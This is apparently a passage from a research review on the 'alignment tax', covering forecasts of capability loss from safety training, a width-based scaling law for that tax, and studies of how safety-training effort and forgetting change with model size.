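*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Before any safety training, it scored how strongly the safety data conflicted with general ability in the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It then sorted the data into four groups by this score and trained on each group separately. Groups with higher scores caused larger losses on MMLU, and the relationship was nearly linear. This is encouraging for forecasting in general, but it rests on only four data points. The score also predicts which data will cause the largest losses, whereas a tax rate for each task should predict which tasks will get worse results.

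Guo and colleagues studied the opposite case, where harmless fine-tuning erodes safety, and got a less encouraging result. They compared training on examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted little, and random examples. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree, so gradient conflict did not predict the loss.

A direct test would start with a helpful-only model and perhaps 20 tasks. Researchers would estimate a safety direction from safe and unsafe answers. For each task, they would calculate the rate τᵢ and the repaired forecast *B*⟨*v*\*, ∇*f*ᵢ⟩, and publish both before training. They would then apply ordinary safety training, with no projection, until the model complied with at most 5% of harmful requests, and compare the forecasts with the drop on each task. With 20 tasks, a rank correlation above about 0.45 would be unlikely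 to arise by chance.

To test whether the angle predicts the capability lost, researchers would need to repeat the training with different random seeds. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight runs of preference training, in which average scores fell by 0.55 points on an extraction task, 3.52 on a JSON task and 30.16 on a routing task. Routing scores fell the most in every run, but extraction scores fell less than JSON scores in only six of the eight. The order of the average losses roughly followed how well each task's format matched the training data. Angles should have to predict the losses better than this simpler measure does. Each safety training run took Huang, Hu and colleagues 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, so 15 such runs would take less than four hours.

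If the forecasts failed, the researchers could find out why by measuring the average shift δ that training actually caused and using it in place of *Bv*\*. If ⟨∇*f*ᵢ, δ⟩ predicted the capability losses, the gradients would be sound, and the error would be in the estimated safety direction or in the assumption that training follows it. If it didn't predict them, the most likely explanation would be that the shift was too large for a straight-line approximation.

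## Whether the tax shrinks as models grow

Even if the angle predicted the capability lost in one model, the tax might differ in a larger one. Young addresses this with a scaling law that relates the tax rate τ to the model's width *d*. Here τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions, and *d* is the number of activations the model computes per token at each layer.

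### The scaling law

Young starts from superposition, which makes some features' directions overlap. The overlap between safety and capability *i* has two parts. The intrinsic overlap γᵢ is what would remain in an infinitely wide model, because of how the two features occur together in the data. The packing residual εᵢ is the extra overlap in a model of finite width. For all capabilities together,

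$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d), \qquad \tau_0 = \sum_i \gamma_i^2.$$

Young calls τ₀ the irreducible tax. To estimate the residue *R*(*d*), Young assumes that *m*′ capabilities have no intrinsic overlap with safety and point in random directions. The squared components of a unit vector along *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/*d*. The residue is therefore about *m*′/*d*, and whether it shrinks depends on how fast *m*′ grows:

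| Unrelated capabilities *m*′ | Residue at *d* = 4,096 | Residue at *d* = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at both widths | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Proportional to √*d* (64, then 128) | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Proportional to *d* (410, then 1,638) | 10% | 10% |

The residue should shrink if a developer tests both models on the same 50 tasks, but not if the developer adds tasks as fast as the models widen.

The residue also shrinks more slowly when some overlap is intrinsic. Squaring γ + ε gives a cross term 2γε, and a typical ε is 1/√*d*. With γ = 0.5, the cross term is about 0.016 at *d* = 4,096, which is more than the whole residue from 50 unrelated capabilities. Quadrupling the width only halves the cross term. Young's full bound includes this term, but the abstract mentions only *m*′/*d*. Adding the squares to get τ₀ assumes that the capabilities are nearly perpendicular.

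Width grows slowly with model size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) infers from one family of models that the number of parameters rises as about the 2.5th power of width. A model with ten times the parameters would be only 2.5 times as wide, and quadrupling the width would take about 33 times the parameters.

### Overlap that lasts

Young's first example of intrinsic overlap is persuasive writing. Persuasive and manipulative writers both work out what the reader believes, choose a framing with emotional force and anticipate objections. The second example is advanced chemistry, where the knowledge that answers a legitimate question may also help someone make a dangerous compound. In Young's view, no amount of scaling would separate such pairs, because the tasks themselves overlap.

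However, a model that draws on the same knowledge for harmless and dangerous requests doesn't have to get worse at the harmless ones. If it can tell the two apart, it could use its knowledge of chemistry to help with homework and still refuse a request for a dangerous synthesis. Young acknowledges that telling them apart may need more than one safety direction. Young also calls γ a property of the data distribution, so a developer might be able to change it by changing the data. "Irreducible" therefore means only that a wider model trained on the same data would still have the overlap.

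Young proposes telling the two kinds of overlap apart by plotting each task's rate τᵢ against width across a family of models. If the rate falls, the overlap is incidental and scaling will reduce it. If it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic and the developer has to change the training objective. Young thinks this test could let researchers answer task by task whether scaling solves alignment.

The falling curves would be very hard to see. At *d* = 4,096, an unrelated task has an average rate of 1/4,096, which corresponds to an angle within about 1° of perpendicular, while the two estimates of the safety direction that Nakamura compared were 31° to 60° apart even after corrections. If the overlaps are random and independent in each model, about 30% of unrelated tasks will have a higher rate in a model four times as wide, so only an average over many tasks would show the decline.

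Under random packing, the plot may not be necessary. In the invented example, maths has a tax rate of 0.25 in the helpful-only model. If that model's width is 4,096, the rate is about 1,000 times the random average, so the overlap must be almost entirely intrinsic and the forecast loss of 5 points would remain in a wider model. A typical random overlap would change the maths score by only 0.16 points, with a gain as likely as a loss. If those invented sensitivities are realistic, then under the law, scaling removes losses too small for a test of 1,000 questions to detect.

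### What random packing leaves out

Some evidence supports the 1/*d* rate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examined the output heads of several language models. An output head is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. The average squared overlap between the tokens' directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, these measurements treat tokens as the features and don't show what happens in the rest of the network. Both limitations matter here because safety and mathematical skill are not tokens, and Young's theory can apply to any layer.

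*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that features which occur together in the data form clusters, which suggests that models don't pack features at random. When a small network is short of space, it may represent a feature using directions shared with related features. This places the feature in the right cluster but loses most of what distinguishes it from the others. In one network, words from medicine, astronomy and chemistry formed groups within a larger science cluster.

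If language models represent safety features this way, a narrow model might barely distinguish "dangerous synthesis" from "chemistry", while a wider one might separate them. The overlap would then be much larger than 1/*d* in the narrow model and would still shrink with width. This is a conjecture, but it would mean that scaling has a much bigger effect than it does under random packing. Young accepts that real models learn structured representations, and is more confident in the prediction that some taxes shrink and others don't than in the exact rate.

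The law also covers only the angle. The size of the shift and each task's sensitivity to it could also change as models grow, so a larger model could have a lower tax rate and still lose more points.

### The comparisons of 2021 and 2022

The first experiments on size, reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), came years before Young's law. They used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, aligned with a prompt rather than by training. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, it made the smaller models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores, and the loss did not clearly depend on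 size. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt confused the small models, and they warned that stronger alignment methods might still lower performance.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF lowered small models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. They described these losses as "severe 'alignment taxes'". The average rose for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no solved examples, and stayed level when it contained some. This suggests that RLHF mostly helped the large models use abilities they already had. RLHF also lowered small models' programming scores and raised large models' scores, though a good prompt improved the large base model slightly more than RLHF did.

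Two features of the experiment favoured the large models. Bai and colleagues collected the human feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data resembled what those models would already write. Their multiple-choice format, which listed the options in the prompt, tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Pretraining may have mattered too. Askell and colleagues trained every model on 400 billion tokens, or about 31,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. If Bai and colleagues' models were pretrained similarly, some of the small models' benchmark losses may have come from the high number of tokens per parameter rather than their size.

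RLHF lowered the small models' average score and raised the large models'. To explain this, Bai and colleagues pointed to evidence that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. Random packing explains the results poorly, because it would raise some scores and lower others, and both effects would fade as models widened.

Another of their experiments better fits the idea that large models have more room to keep features apart. They trained preference models, which predict the answers people prefer, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. However, this reduction comes from a conflict between two aims of alignment, not a loss of capability.

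### Later results

Later experiments show that large models can still lose a great deal of benchmark performance. In *Safety Tax*, training on the DirectRefusal dataset lowered the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model's average score by 30.9 points. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, the same dataset lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's average by 39.3 points. The smaller model lost more, but the two papers averaged different sets of tests. The choice of dataset made a bigger difference, since the smaller model lost only 17.1 points when trained on STAR-1, another safety dataset.

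The training method also matters. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared full training with low-rank updates in models of three sizes. Full training reduced reasoning performance at every size, while low-rank updates mostly preserved it. There was no sign that the largest model lost less performance than the smaller ones. With low-rank updates, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on programming tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

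*The Alignment Veto* (2025) defined the safety tax differently, as how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions about a country's culture than benign ones, and found no clear effect of model size. The correlation between this tax and size was 0.17 across 17 models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Within two model families, the refusal gap widened with each stage of alignment training.

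Most of the other evidence concerns ordinary fine-tuning, which may differ from safety training, and it is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress and larger ones retained more, which supports Bai and colleagues' explanation. But that progress takes more compute in a large model, so the larger models lost substantially more when the loss is measured in GPU-hours.

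Other studies found no benefit from size. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off between learning science questions and keeping earlier skills, although the larger models started out more capable. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most capabilities, though smaller models forgot more about how to cite sources. Harmon and colleagues list a 2025 study, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning*, in which forgetting got worse as models grew.

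*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still forgot badly at high learning rates, but with well-chosen settings it learned the new task about as well and forgot little or nothing. If the learning rate at which severe forgetting begins varies with model size, using the same learning rate for every model could create a trend with size that better tuning would remove.

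### The effort needed to reach a safety target

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the work of making a model safe grows with its size. For each type of risk, Canale fixes a safety target and models the burden of reaching it as

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha},$$

where *N* is a measure of capability, such as the number of parameters. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to *N*, then scaling helps when α is below 1, because the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget. The burden keeps pace at α = 1. Above 1 its share grows, which Canale calls alignment debt. Like Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions, the framework allows the required effort to change as models improve.

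Canale proposes three ways to measure the burden: the number of failures that a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed to reach the target, and the capability lost in reaching it. The third is the alignment tax at a fixed safety level. Canale's experiments measure only the second.

The first study reanalyses public data on Pythia models, which all had the same pretraining data. The models were spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In adversarial training, each model learned from messages that an automated search had altered to fool it. The burden was the compute needed to cut the attack's success rate to 10% without losing more than 2 points of accuracy on ordinary messages. The burden's exponent was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78).

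For a model ten times larger, this exponent implies

$$10^{0.60} \approx 4$$

times the effort. If the smaller model needs 100 GPU-hours, the larger one needs about 400, or between about 260 and 600 across the interval. Because the budget is ten times larger, the share spent on this defence falls by 60%.

The interval around the 0.60 exponent understates the uncertainty because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model had up to 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest had 5, which Canale thinks probably inflated the tax for small models and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds and gave an exponent of 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be conclusive.

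In the second study, Canale used one recipe, with low-rank updates, to train Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training aimed to make them avoid false answers, stop choosing risky answers about matters such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown ("stated dispositions"), and stop agreeing with whatever view the user expresses (sycophancy). The intervals below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they account for estimating several exponents at once.

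| Target | Exponent α | Interval | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, resisting attacks | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| Qwen2.5, truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Qwen2.5, stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |

Canale concludes that scaling helps with the first three but reaches no conclusion about sycophancy. Two extra training runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the estimated exponent for sycophancy to 0.83, but the interval, 0.52 to 1.15, still included 1.

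The result for truthfulness depends heavily on the models' initial error rates. Before correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, and the target was 10%. When Canale instead asked each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. The result for dispositions barely changed under a similar check.

Both exponents were also higher among models with at least 7 billion parameters, at 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. Canale does not rule out that the burden grows in proportion to size among the largest models. In a replication on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, both exponents were again below 1, but the conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model.

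Canale proves that one should expect rising exponents if the burden is a sum of several power laws. Suppose it is 10*n*^0.3 + 0.1*n*^1.2, where *n* is size relative to the smallest model. The burden is 10.1 at *n* = 1 and about 65 at *n* = 100, and a single power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.40. Extending that trend to *n* = 10,000 predicts a burden of about 420, but the true value is about 6,500 because the faster-growing term now makes up most of the total.

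None of these exponents tests Young's law, because they measure the effort of correction and not the capability lost. A model could reach its target after a few examples and lose much of its ability in maths, or need a long correction that leaves maths intact. Canale counted a Qwen2.5 run as successful only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value, which limits the loss that Young wants to explain. The smallest model met the truthfulness and disposition targets under that limit in only one of six runs, because it lost capability during the correction. That agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding for small models, but it doesn't show how the loss changes with size.

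### What a decisive measurement would hold fixed

Researchers could measure the tax across sizes by training a family of helpful-only models on the same data and bringing each to the same safety level, such as complying with at most 5% of harmful requests. They would keep the safety data, training method and test format the same throughout. They should tune the learning rate separately for each size, since a good rate for one may be bad for another, and give each size the same number of attempts to find the best settings.

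Tokens per parameter would also have to stay constant, or vary separately from size. Testing Young's law would require separating width from size too. In Askell and colleagues' models, width was always 128 times the number of layers, so comparing them can't separate the effect of width from that of size. Comparing a wide, shallow model with a narrow, deep one that has the same number of parameters would help.

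Benchmark points are a poor unit for this comparison. A small model that scores 27% on four-option questions is only 2 points above guessing, so its score can't fall much further. The tax could therefore seem to grow with size simply because larger models score higher. Canale suggests converting the lost points into an equivalent amount of training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points at some size, a model that loses 3 points performs like one trained with about a third of the compute. Gains count as negative taxes, so a power law can't be fitted to them, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

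The experiment would need many runs, and Canale recommends at least five model sizes across a hundredfold range. To estimate an exponent to within 0.1 from only five sizes, researchers would have to measure the burden at each size to within about 11%. To test Young's law as well, they would calculate each task's rate before safety training. The results would support the law if losses shrank with width on the tasks whose rates shrank, and persisted on the tasks whose rates levelled off.
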